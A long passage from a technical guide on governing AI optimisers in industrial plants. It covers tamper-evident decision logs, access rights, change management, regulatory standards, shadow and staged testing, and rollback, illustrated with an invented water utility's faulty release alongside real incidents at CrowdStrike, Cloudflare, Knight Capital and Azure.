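| Pattern in the log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Numbers continue, but a batch of entries arrived late | The network failed and the buffer worked |
| Numbers continue, but the times jump | The optimiser stopped, or someone changed its clock |
| Numbers are missing | The system lost records, or someone deleted them |
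| Numbers start again from 1 | Someone reinstalled the software or reset the counter |

The company also has to decide what happens if the buffer fills up or the disk fails. An optimiser meant to save electricity can hand over to conventional control when it cannot log, because the town still gets its water and loses only the saving. If the handover is risky, it may be safer to let the optimiser continue and log the outage from another machine.

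### Linking each record to the one before

Someone who can edit a plain log can also renumber it. The hash function that gives each release its fingerprint can make such changes detectable. In a hash chain, the software processes each new record in two steps:

1. It computes the hash of the record.
2. It joins this to the previous link of the chain and hashes the two together, which gives the new link.

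The link for record n is hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, H(recordₙ)), where H is a cryptographic hash function. Haber and Stornetta proposed linking documents in a similar way in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), so that even the timestamping service could not backdate a document unnoticed.

Suppose an employee at the invented company wants to hide the fault in release 15. In the record for 00:05, the employee changes the town demand passed to the model from 100 to 400 m³/h. This changes the record's hash, and therefore its link and every later link. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the stored links no longer match from 00:05 onwards. Deleting a record or swapping two has the same effect.

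However, an employee who controls the whole log can recompute the later links as well. A year of records takes up 4.2 GB, which an ordinary computer can hash in under a minute. The resulting chain is consistent but contains a false record. The chain helps detect the change only if someone else has a copy of one of the original links the employee replaced.

### Proving that one record belongs to the log

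A chain is also awkward for an outsider who wants to check a single record. To check the second record of the year against the last link, they need the link before it and the hashes of the 105,118 records after it, about 3.4 MB in total. The same check with a Merkle tree takes far less data.

With four records, the software hashes each one, giving a, b, c and d. It then hashes these in pairs to get ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d). Finally, it hashes the two results together to get the root, H(ab, cd), which changes if any record changes.

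To prove that the second record belongs to the log, the company hands over the record and two hashes, a and cd. The outsider then:

1. hashes the record to get b;
2. combines a and b to get ab;
3. combines ab and cd, and compares the result with the root.

The outsider never sees the other three records. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. Sixteen hashes are enough for 65,536 records and 17 for 131,072, so a year of 105,120 records needs 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes each.

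The root of a live log changes with every new record. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses this with a tree that can also provide a short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's records, unchanged. An insurer with yesterday's root could check this without reading any pump decisions. Public logs of website security certificates work on the same principle.

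A single water company may not need a tree at first, because its staff can recheck a year's chain in a minute. The tree becomes useful when a regulator, insurer or supplier needs to verify a few records but should not see the rest.

### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

Whichever structure it uses, the company has to give the latest hash to someone it does not control, such as a regulator, an insurer or a commercial timestamping service. The outsider stores the 32-byte hash and its arrival time, and learns nothing useful about the plant. If the company later produces a log that does not reproduce that hash, the log has changed.

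How often the operator lodges a hash determines how much of the log someone can rewrite unnoticed. If the invented company lodges one once a day at midnight, the records from the night of the incident still have no outside protection when staff start arguing at 10:00, and anyone who controls the log has another 14 hours to alter them. Hourly hashes would reduce this to an hour at most, and a year of them would take up about 280 kB. Staff should also be able to lodge a hash by hand as soon as they suspect an incident.

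A matching hash shows that the record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that it was true when the optimiser wrote it. Release 15 recorded a town demand of 100 m³/h when the real figure was 400 m³/h. A hash chain would preserve that false figure, or a wrong timestamp from a slow clock. Investigators still have to compare the log with the historian, the controller's records and any copy the supplier holds.

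Staff cannot edit an old entry without breaking the chain, so they correct a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one and gives the right value, their name and the reason. Both versions remain visible.

### Who may write, read and delete

The data team maintains the optimiser, and one of its members may have approved the faulty input table, so the team should not be able to rewrite the log. This restriction also protects against accidents, which are more common than deliberate tampering, such as a maintenance script deleting old files to free disk space. It also protects against an intruder who steals a maintainer's password. The optimiser's own account should be unable to change old entries too, since a software fault or an intruder could use it to destroy evidence.

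The company could divide the rights like this:

| Who | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser's account | Add entries | Read, change or delete entries |
| Control-room staff | Read entries, add comments | Change or delete entries |
| Data team and supplier | Read plant readings and decisions | Change or delete entries, see staff names |
| Log administrators | Manage storage, delete expired records with a second person's approval | Change the optimiser |
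| Investigators | Read everything relevant after an incident | Change or delete entries |

The log server should enforce these limits, and someone other than the optimiser's maintainers should run it. In a small company where one person does both jobs, outside hashes matter even more, because they're the only check on that person.

Read access to data needs its own log. In their example of an industrial generator, CISA and its partners require a record of any access or changes to the combined plant data. They also advise operators to find out how AI suppliers access and use the data, especially from abroad or through the cloud.

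Investigators also need access, and the Iberian inquiries show the problems that arise when nobody has agreed the terms in advance. The Spanish committee depended on voluntary cooperation. Some substations belonged jointly to several companies, which debated whether to cooperate, and their data arrived late even though the joint company had it soon after the committee asked. The committee also asked 67 organisations for permission to publish the information they had supplied. One agreed, six refused, three wanted to approve the content first and 57 gave no express permission.

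*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American electricity research institute EPRI, lists independence, unrestricted access to evidence and clear rules for sensitive information as prerequisites for an effective investigation. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and Iberdrola supplied many of its measurements. A water company would face a similar conflict of interest if its supplier investigated the supplier's own optimiser. The water company could avoid some of this problem by naming an independent investigator in the contract and stating which records that person may see.

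### Sending the log out of the plant

The company should keep a second copy of the log outside the OT network, so that a fire or an attack on the plant cannot destroy it. But any connection for sending data out could also let an attacker in. When plant data must reach business networks, CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer and "audited staging buffers", meaning intermediate stores with a record of what passes through.

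The strictest form of one-way transfer uses a data diode. It has a light transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back.

Data crosses the diode in only one direction, so the receiving server can't confirm that a record arrived. The plant should therefore send each record more than once and keep its own copy for months. If the receiving server detects that entry 5,211 is missing, a member of staff has to ask the plant to send it again. Each side also needs its own time source, because an ordinary NTP exchange needs messages in both directions and won't work across the diode.

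When a record reaches the end of its retention period, the company can delete the contents and keep the hash. Later links in the hash chain can still be verified, and anyone can see that a record once existed. A new entry should state which records the company deleted, when, under which rule and with whose approval. The company also has to delete the copy of the contents stored outside the plant.

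Some deleted records would be easy to guess from their hashes. If an entry contains only an operator's code and the word "approved", someone could hash the entry with every possible code until one matched. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and deleting that number along with the contents.

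## Approving and testing a new version before it takes control

Decision records are useful for testing new releases as well as for investigating incidents. Before letting a new release control any pumps, a company that has stored a year of its optimiser's inputs can run the release on them and see what it would have proposed.

That test belongs in the middle of a longer sequence:

1. Describe the change by comparing the new manifest with the old one.
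2. Judge how the change could affect safety and decide who has to approve it.
3. Run the new release on stored decisions.
4. Run it in shadow, on live inputs but without letting its outputs reach the plant.
5. Put it into service in stages, at a few sites or for a small share of decisions first.

Before testing starts, the company should write down which measurements will stop the release, because people who have worked on a release for a month can usually find an explanation for an odd result.

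For release 15 at the invented water company, the first step would have produced one line: the new input table omits three of the four district meters. An engineer who knew that the software adds up the readings from all four meters to get the town's demand could have rejected the release on that line alone.

### What the rules count as a change

Chemical plants have long carried out the first two steps under the name "management of change". OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, requires it for processes that involve large quantities of hazardous chemicals. *Management of Change* (2004), part of a US Department of Energy handbook, reproduces the rule. Employers must have written procedures for changing chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any change, they must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long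 the change is needed and who must authorise it. A parallel federal rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024), lists the same five points.

The rule exempts "replacements in kind", such as a new pump built to the same specification. A retrained model should go through the procedure even if it has the same file size and the same types of input and output as the old one. It can give different answers to the same readings, and testing is the only way to find out how different they are.

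OSHA also requires employers to document safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures and flows. An optimiser's operating limits should lie within these, and a release that changes the optimiser's limits should get the closest review.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires the effect on safety to be analysed before such a system is modified. An optimiser is normally separate from the safety system but can still affect it. If a new release saves energy by running a tank closer to its limit, the safety system may have to act more often than its designers assumed.

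The current standard for grid companies in North America, CIP-010-4, requires them to keep a "baseline configuration" of each important system: its operating system or firmware, other software, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise any departure from this list and update the list within 30 days. The successor, CIP-010-5, drops the baseline. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order from the US federal energy regulator, approved it in March 2026 along with ten other standards, including the new version of the logging rule CIP-007. All 11 take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), a notice from one of NERC's regional bodies, and companies may adopt them earlier.

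NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains that the old rule made companies focus on documenting past changes, which becomes harder as more systems update themselves. The new rule requires them to authorise any change that alters the behaviour of a cyber security control, such as a firewall rule or a password policy. New optimiser software might count as such a change, but new weights or a new input table probably would not. For the most critical systems, companies must also test a change first and document how the test environment differs from the real one. This is good practice for any optimiser, but the required test covers only security controls, so Release 15 would have passed because it changed no firewalls or passwords.

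The EU's AI Act applies a broader test, but only to high-risk systems: whether the change is a substantial modification. A substantially modified system is legally a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a page of its official guide to the Act. For systems that keep learning, changes to the algorithm and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed at the start.

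### Approving each update or the update procedure

If a model retrains every day, approving each update means 365 approvals a year. Someone who has approved 200 uneventful releases is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

The alternative is to approve the procedure that produces the updates. The AI Act's allowance for learning systems points this way. So does NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024), the final draft of CIP-010-5, which accepts as evidence change records "authorizing systems to automate changes". Such an approval is only as good as its bounds. The invented company might approve daily retraining on these terms:

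- Only the weights may change. A new input table, limit or objective needs a person's approval.
- The training data come from a fixed list of meters, and the software excludes readings flagged as bad.
- Each candidate has to pass a fixed set of tests on stored decisions.
- Its proposals may differ by at most 10% from those of a reference release that engineers have examined in full.
- If a candidate fails, yesterday's release stays in control and the software notifies the data team.
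- The approval expires after six months.

Each release has to be compared with a fixed reference because small daily changes can add up. If each day's release could propose flows up to 2% lower than the previous day's, a flow of 500 m³/h could fall to 273 m³/h in 30 days without breaking the rule.

Release 15 changed the input table, so it would have fallen outside this procedure and needed human review. However, if the automatic tests miss a kind of problem, they will miss it in every later release, whereas a careful reviewer sometimes notices a problem that nobody thought to test for. For most plants, it makes sense to approve new weights automatically and have a person approve everything else, as well as examine one of the automatic releases in full about once a month.

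### Testing on stored decisions

To test release 15 on stored decisions, the invented company would give it the inputs from past records and compare its proposals with those of release 14. An ordinary computer could work through a year of records much faster than the plant produced them, because it would not have to wait five minutes between decisions. The engineers would then review the differences, starting with the largest. On a night like that of the incident, they would find that one release proposed 100 m³/h and the other 500 m³/h.

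Replaying a year of stored decisions can test a new version against a heatwave, a burst main and a public holiday in one afternoon, but only if these events happened during that year and the log kept the full inputs.

The test also cannot show whether release 15 would have detected a falling reservoir level and corrected its decisions, because the stored levels result from release 14's decisions. With a demand of 400 m³/h and a flow of 500 m³/h, the stored level rises by 0.05 m an hour, so release 15 would receive readings from a reservoir that was filling normally, however little water it proposed to pump. If release 15 had been in control, the level would have dropped to 2.9 m by 04:00.

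Stored data can also make a bad model look good. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on records from a building's conventional controller, which followed fixed rules and often repeated the same settings. The models predicted energy use well, but often did so from conditions such as the weather, without using the settings. This made them useless for choosing settings, but the usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem.

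The researchers' remedy was a set of tests based on engineering knowledge. They changed one setting in a recorded situation and checked whether the model's prediction moved as it should. For example, two chillers (machines that cool water) use more energy than one when a building needs little cooling, and less when it needs a lot. They tested a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They sometimes accepted a larger prediction error to get a better score.

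The water company could write similar tests to check that the predicted demand for the town rises when demand in any one district rises by 100 m³/h. Release 15 would have failed these tests for three districts out of four.

### Running in shadow

In a shadow run, the new release reads live data and calculates a proposal every five minutes while the old release controls the plant. The new release's account should not have permission to send setpoints, so that a configuration mistake cannot give it control of the pumps.

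A shadow run would have exposed release 15's fault at the first night-time decision, when it would have proposed 100 m³/h against release 14's 500 m³/h. The comparison needs an alarm so that someone notices the difference. A shadow run also tests what stored data cannot, such as whether the new release connects to the right meters, handles late readings and finishes its calculation in time.

A difference between the two releases' outputs is a reason to investigate, but it does not show which release is wrong. A different output may be an improvement, as when Google's cooling system produced unusual settings that saved energy. A new release that always matched the old one would offer no benefit. Matching outputs are also weak evidence that the new release is correct, because both releases may share a fault.

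Like a test on stored decisions, a shadow run cannot show how the plant would respond to the new version over time. Release 15 could propose 100 m³/h every night for a month while release 14 kept the reservoir full. A simulation can partly show that response. The invented reservoir can be simulated in a spreadsheet that changes the level each hour by the inflow minus the demand, divided by 2,000 m². A cooling plant is much harder to simulate. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their cooling plant, so they had to learn from the plant itself.

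### How long a trial has to last

Suppose a release runs in shadow for 14 days and nobody finds a faulty proposal. At 288 decisions a day, that makes 4,032 decisions without a fault. If every decision had the same chance p of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance of finding no fault in n decisions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a trial this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

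p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 4,032, the bound is 0.07%, or about 78 faulty decisions a year.

This figure is unreliable because decisions five minutes apart are not independent. They share the same weather, meters and faults. Release 15 made 48 decisions between midnight and 04:00, and all 48 were wrong for the same reason. If the decisions within a day are all right or all wrong, the trial contains only 14 independent observations, and the bound is 19% of days, or about 70 bad days a year.

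| Faultless days | 95% upper bound on the share of bad days |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even these bounds may be too low, since neighbouring days also resemble each other. Fourteen mild days in October provide almost no evidence about a heatwave. Testing at several stations at once helps less than it seems to if they all have the same weather. A test recorded as "faultless" may also have had faults that nobody noticed.

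No company will wait 299 days for each release. It makes more sense to test the release on stored decisions from all seasons, check the live connections in a shadow run of a few weeks, and then limit the damage an undetected fault could do when the release takes control. With daily retraining, 14 faultless days come from 14 different releases, so they are evidence about the update procedure but only weak evidence about any single release. This is another reason to define the procedure precisely.

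### A live trial in two cooling plants

Luo and colleagues went beyond shadow runs and let a learned controller run two real cooling plants. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. The team, from Google, its DeepMind laboratory and the building controls supplier Trane, built on Google's earlier work in data centres. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

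Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 values, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. For three months at each site, it alternated daily with Trane's conventional controller so both had similar weather and demand. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant still showed the effects of the previous controller. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

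The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the 9% figure for the campus and describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The developers reported these results themselves, although they had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

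The controller had 59 limits on its own commands, which it could never break. Another 24 limits applied to measurements such as temperatures, which depend on how the plant responds, so the controller could only rule out commands that it predicted would break them. It still sometimes broke these limits, at a rate comparable to the conventional controller's. Some of them turned out to be too tight for either controller.

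An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the learned controller's commands. Control returned automatically to the conventional system if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if it found no permitted command. Staff could also turn the learned controller off at any time, and Trane had to turn it back on by hand.

The savings cannot be attributed to any one release, because the model retrained every day and, during the trial, the team fixed software, relaxed limits and several times changed the program that carried out the commands. The researchers suggest that more data, the software fixes and autumn weather may explain why savings grew over time, but they could not measure how much each of their improvements contributed.

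Alternating controllers daily for three months gives each one about 45 days. Even if none of those days had gone badly, the upper bound on the rate of bad days would be about 6%. A trial of this length is enough to measure an energy saving but not to show that serious failures are rare.

Alternating days would also work poorly for a reservoir, because one day's decisions affect the next day's level. At the invented company, the level fell from 3.5 to 2.9 m overnight under release 15 but reached its lowest point at 10:00, under release 14. In a comparison that discarded only the two hours after the 04:00 handover, the shortage would have counted against release 14.

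### Releasing in stages

The first stage should be somewhere a mistake does little harm. A company with 40 pumping stations could start with one that has a large reservoir and a second source of water, during the data team's working hours.

A company with a single station can limit the new release's authority instead. Suppose release 15 had been allowed, for its first week, to set the flow no more than 50 m³/h above or below release 14's proposal. The station would have pumped 450 m³/h on the first night, and the level at 04:00 would have been 3.6 m instead of 2.9 m. The limit would not have removed the fault, but the town would still have had enough water.

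This requires the old release to keep running in shadow after it gives up control. The same arrangement provides one of the measurements that can stop the new one:

| Measurement | Stop the release if | Time on the invented night | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the old release's proposal | It exceeds 200 m³/h for three decisions in a row | 00:10 | 3.475 m |
| Demand passed to the model, compared with demand calculated from the flow and the change in level | They differ by more than 25% over an hour | 01:00 | 3.35 m |
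| Reservoir level | It falls for two hours when it should be rising | 02:00 | 3.2 m |

The rule that compares releases is the fastest but gives the most false alarms, because a better release will also sometimes differ from the old one. The rule based on a falling level is the slowest, but it does not depend on either release being right. Each rule needs a named person who may overrule it, and the log should record each time they do.

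### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A staged release protects a company only if every kind of change goes through it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that put more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two kinds of update to its protection software. New versions of the program go through extensive testing. Between versions, the company sends out small content files that specify which suspicious behaviour the program should look for. The company describes these files as configuration data, separate from its AI models, and did not roll them out in stages.

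The fault had existed since February. A new type of detection rule was defined with 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because, in all 12 automated test cases, the last field of the rules contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never had to read the missing value. The first four rules sent to customers, in March and April, worked for the same reason.

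On 19 July, one of two new rules required a specific value in field 21. A checking program approved the rule because it, too, assumed that there would be 21 values. When the software on customers' computers applied the rule, it tried to read a value beyond the end of its list. Part of that software runs in the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* says the release was based on the tests in March, trust in the checking program and earlier successful deployments. None of these had tested field 21 with a specific value, so more successes of the same kind would have given no evidence about that case.

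By August 2024 CrowdStrike had corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and written tests that put a specific value in every field. It now tests each new rule before release, then sends it to successively larger groups of computers, waiting after each step. Customers can choose when and where they receive the updates.

Release 15 has a similar fault. Its model was trained on the total of four meters but receives the reading of only one. Checking at start-up that the input table lists every meter used in training would catch this. Like CrowdStrike's files, an input table looks like data rather than software, so changes to it can easily bypass the process for software changes. NERC's rationale for CIP-010-5, published three months before the CrowdStrike failure, excludes regular updates to anti-malware signatures from the changes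 that need authorisation, on the grounds that they don't alter how the protection works.

The wait between stages must be long enough for any harm to appear. Computers crashed soon after they received CrowdStrike's file, so a short wait with a small group would have been enough to reveal the fault. The hypothetical reservoir took ten hours to reach its lowest level, so each stage there should include at least one full night and the following morning.

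## Rolling back a faulty update

A staged release limits the harm a fault can do, but some faults will still reach the plant. Staff then have to withdraw the release without adding to the damage. A full rollback has eight steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Save the evidence that the rollback would destroy.
3. Stop further updates.
4. Choose what takes over: an earlier release, conventional automation or a person.
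5. Transfer control smoothly.
6. Confirm the change at every site.
7. Correct the state of the plant.
8. Record the rollback as a decision.

When staff at the invented water company restored release 14 at 04:00, the reservoir stood at 2.9 m. It would have stood at 3.7 m if release 14 had run all night. Restoring the software did not make up the 0.8 m shortfall, which staff still had to correct later.

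### Cloudflare's two hours of diagnosis

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. A machine-learning model scores each request for how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. The model depends on a "feature file", which lists the traits it uses to score requests. In November 2025 Cloudflare generated a new feature file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

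Cloudflare (2025) describes how one of these files stopped much of its traffic on 18 November. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see some underlying tables. The program that built the feature file requested a list of columns without specifying the database, so it began receiving duplicates. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size. It normally listed about 60 features, but now it exceeded the 200 for which the traffic-handling software had reserved memory. The software couldn't handle the error and crashed.

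Customers on an older version of that software saw no errors, but all their traffic received a score of zero. Anyone who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

Cloudflare's engineers found the fault hard to recognise because they were updating the database cluster gradually. A job that ran every five minutes produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part of the cluster and a good file otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which looked more like an attack than an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down by coincidence.

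| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors in customer traffic (elsewhere the account gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two affected services around the failing software |
| 13:37 | Confident that the file is the trigger, engineers turn to restoring an earlier one |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files, and an old file works in a test |
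| 14:30 | A good file is in place worldwide and the main impact ends |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Diagnosis took 126 minutes, from the first automated alarm to the decision to focus on rollback. Restoring the main service took another 53 minutes, of which only six were between the successful test and the worldwide fix. The remaining services took another two and a half hours, partly because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard.

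Logging the file's fingerprint on each machine would probably have shortened the diagnosis. The failures would have coincided with one set of fingerprints and the recoveries with another, a pattern that an attack would not explain.

### Knight Capital's repair made things worse

Acting quickly on a wrong diagnosis can be worse than waiting. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after an update missed one server. The main source is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

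Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. From 27 July, Knight installed new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked. All the servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight had not retested the function after the move.

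When trading opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth began sending orders continuously. Staff left the router connected to the market while they looked for the fault. At one point they tried removing the new code from the seven working servers. Incoming orders still carried the reused setting, which now switched on Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

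The staff had restored the old code but not the old meaning of the setting.

Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 09:30. From about 08:01, an internal system sent 97 e-mails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC said that a check by a second technician could have revealed the missed server, and criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013), much less than its trading loss.

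Cloudflare's engineers spent two hours looking for the cause before they restored the old file, and Knight's engineers acted before they understood the cause. Both companies needed an early step that was safe whatever the cause. Cloudflare could have let traffic through without fresh bot scores, as it later acknowledged, and Knight could have disconnected its router. For an optimiser, that step is to remove its control of the plant and run a tested fallback while engineers look for the fault.

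### Saving evidence and stopping updates

Staff can take away control by removing the optimiser's permission to send setpoints while leaving the program running. This protects the plant from further bad values and preserves evidence that a restart would erase:

- the input table and other files as the program loaded them, which may differ from the copies on disk;
- running averages and other values that the program carries from one decision to the next;
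- commands still waiting in a queue;
- decision records that have not yet reached the log server;
- files on disk that the installer is about to overwrite.

Copying all this takes minutes. A ten-minute delay would lower the invented reservoir by only 2.5 cm, even if release 15 stayed in control. In a server hall that overheats within minutes, staff should switch to the fallback first and copy the evidence afterwards. A supplier has another reason to make the copy, because the AI Act limits how a provider may alter a high-risk system while investigating a serious incident.

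Next, staff have to stop anything that could reintroduce the fault. If Cloudflare had inserted a good file without stopping the job that ran every five minutes, the next run could have replaced it with a bad one. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' applications, failed worldwide on 29 October 2025. Microsoft's engineers blocked all configuration changes at 17:30 UTC and began restoring an earlier configuration ten minutes later, according to InfoQ (2025).

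The updates a water company should stop include automatic retraining, remote updates from the supplier and any scheduled job that installs the latest release. The numbered instructions described earlier protect against an old installer that runs late, but a scheduler could still bring back release 15 by correctly issuing instruction 43, "run the newest release". Staff should therefore mark release 15 as withdrawn, and the control server should refuse to load it until a named person lifts the ban.

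### Choosing what takes over

| Target | Useful when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release | The fault arrived with the new release | The old release has the same fault or a worse one, or misreads today's inputs |
| Conventional automation | The fault lies in the model or its inputs, or nobody knows the cause | Its fixed rules assume that the plant starts from a normal state, or they are out of date |
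| Manual control | The process is slow and has few setpoints | The plant changes faster than staff can follow, or they are out of practice |
| Holding the last setpoint | Control needs to bridge a few minutes | The last setpoint is itself wrong, or conditions are about to change |

When an optimiser stops, the system often holds the last setpoint by default. At the invented reservoir, this would have been the worst choice, because the last setpoint of 100 m³/h would have let the level keep falling, to 2.6 m at 06:00 and past the 2.0 m minimum at 07:00.

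Conventional automation could have failed there too, because the reservoir was already depleted. Suppose the company's old rule, which works well from a full reservoir, starts the pumps at full capacity when the level drops to 2.5 m and stops them at 4.5 m. At 04:00, with the level at 2.9 m, the rule would have switched the pumps off. The town would have drawn the reservoir down to 2.5 m by 06:00, just as the morning peak began, and even with the pumps then at full capacity, the level would have fallen to 1.7 m by 10:00.

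Manual control would have suited this reservoir, where operators set only one flow and have hours to correct a mistake. It would suit the cooling plants in Luo and colleagues' trial much less, because the controller there chose 12 values every five minutes. CISA and its partners advise operators to include steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system in their existing safety and incident procedures, so that staff do not have to improvise them.

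### When the previous release is the wrong one

Many systems store a "last known good" version for rollback, but that label is only as reliable as the test the version passed to earn it. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains how a bad configuration earned the label at Microsoft on 29 October. A sequence of customer changes, processed by two versions of Microsoft's software, produced incompatible data. The system checked the servers' health at each stage of the rollout before starting the next, but the data caused crashes only in a clean-up task that ran later. Every check therefore passed, and the configuration spread worldwide and was saved as the last known good version before the servers started to crash.

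Microsoft has since made the processing immediate, so a fault appears within 10 seconds at each stage. Staff can also now return to any earlier snapshot. An operator of slower equipment should keep several old releases and wait longer before judging a new one good.

An old release may also misread new data. Suppose the water company had switched its district meters from m³/h to litres per second along with release 15. Release 14 would have read the town's demand of 400 m³/h as 111 m³/h and pumped almost as little as release 15 did. Before restoring a release, staff should compare its manifest with the current inputs, and the program should reject readings in the wrong units.

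The same applies to data that the optimiser writes for its own use, such as a file of recent averages. If release 15 saves the file in a new format, release 14 may fail to open it. Software teams avoid this by changing a format over two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. After either release, the team can go back one release without losing data.

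Rollback also brings back any faults that the newer release fixed. Release 14 might have a security hole that release 15 closed, or might plan badly in hard frost. A known fault may still be acceptable for a while. The frost problem hardly matters in summer, and a security hole matters less if staff can disconnect the server from outside networks. The company should list each old release's known faults and the conditions in which staff must not use it, because staff won't search old bug reports during a night-time incident. The list should also include changes to the plant, since a release from before a pump was replaced may assume the wrong capacity.

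### Transferring control smoothly

At the moment of a switch, the outgoing and incoming controllers usually produce different settings. At 04:00 release 15 was holding the flow at 100 m³/h, while release 14 would set it to 500. If the pumps speed up abruptly, the pressure can surge and damage pipes. Raising the flow by 100 m³/h each minute takes four minutes and delivers about 13 m³ less water to the reservoir than an immediate switch, a difference of less than a centimetre in its level.

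Conventional controllers can also cause a jump when they take over. Many add up the gap between the setpoint and the measured value over time, so that a lasting error produces a growing correction. If such a controller keeps calculating while another one runs the plant, its total can grow for hours because its corrections have no effect. When it takes over, it may output an extreme value. Engineers prevent this through bumpless transfer, in which the standby controller tracks the output currently applied to the plant so that its own first output matches. Google's cooling system also had a smooth transfer to conventional rules, although Gamble and Gao do not explain how it worked.

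Only one controller should be able to write setpoints at any time, or the flow could alternate between 100 and 500 m³/h every few minutes. The control server should remove release 15's write permission, discard its queued commands once staff have copied them, and only then give release 14 write permission. Release 14 also needs current readings, because if it starts from a state saved at midnight, its running averages will be four hours old.

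### Confirming the change at every site

An installer's message that a rollback succeeded shows only that the installer finished. The fingerprint F in each station's next decision record is better evidence. In a company with 40 stations, staff need 40 matching fingerprints, because even one missed machine can cause harm (Knight's loss began with one server out of eight). If a station does not respond, staff should assume it is still running the faulty release and telephone or visit it.

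The sites may need to change at different times. If 40 stations start refilling their reservoirs in the same minute, they may overload a shared water main or power supply. Microsoft faced a similar problem in October 2025 and returned traffic to its servers gradually to avoid overloading them, according to its statement in The Stack. It also sometimes tests a rollback in one place first. Its *Azure status history* (2026) records that during an incident with its network gateways on 30 September and 1 October this year, engineers began the rollback in a single region and checked the results there. By then, the affected gateways had reconnected automatically with their last known good configurations, so the engineers had time to be careful.

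Restarting can also take far longer than staff expect. In a later post, also titled *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain why the recovery in October took about 4.5 hours. Each server kept a local copy of its customers' configurations in a form it could load quickly. A defect in the recovery process discarded these copies, so the servers had to fetch and convert hundreds of thousands of configurations again. With the copies intact, a restart took about an hour. In March 2026 Microsoft was working to cut this to under 10 minutes, mainly by loading only the configurations of customers with active traffic. An operator should measure how long each old release takes to start from scratch, because the restart uses up part of the time the plant has left to recover.

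### The deadline at the reservoir

A rollback changes future decisions but does not undo the effects of past ones. For example, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty file in 2024, but this could not repair computers already stuck in reboot loops. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a case in which reversing the effects of a software fault took longer than stopping it. A new clean-up task should have removed only the blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Because of a bug, it requested all the blocks and began deleting them. It had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before engineers stopped it. Restoring the blocks, about 300 of them by hand, took most of the outage's 6 hours and 7 minutes.

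Cloudflare could rebuild the deleted settings from its data. A reservoir needs water, and the pumps can deliver only so much before the morning.

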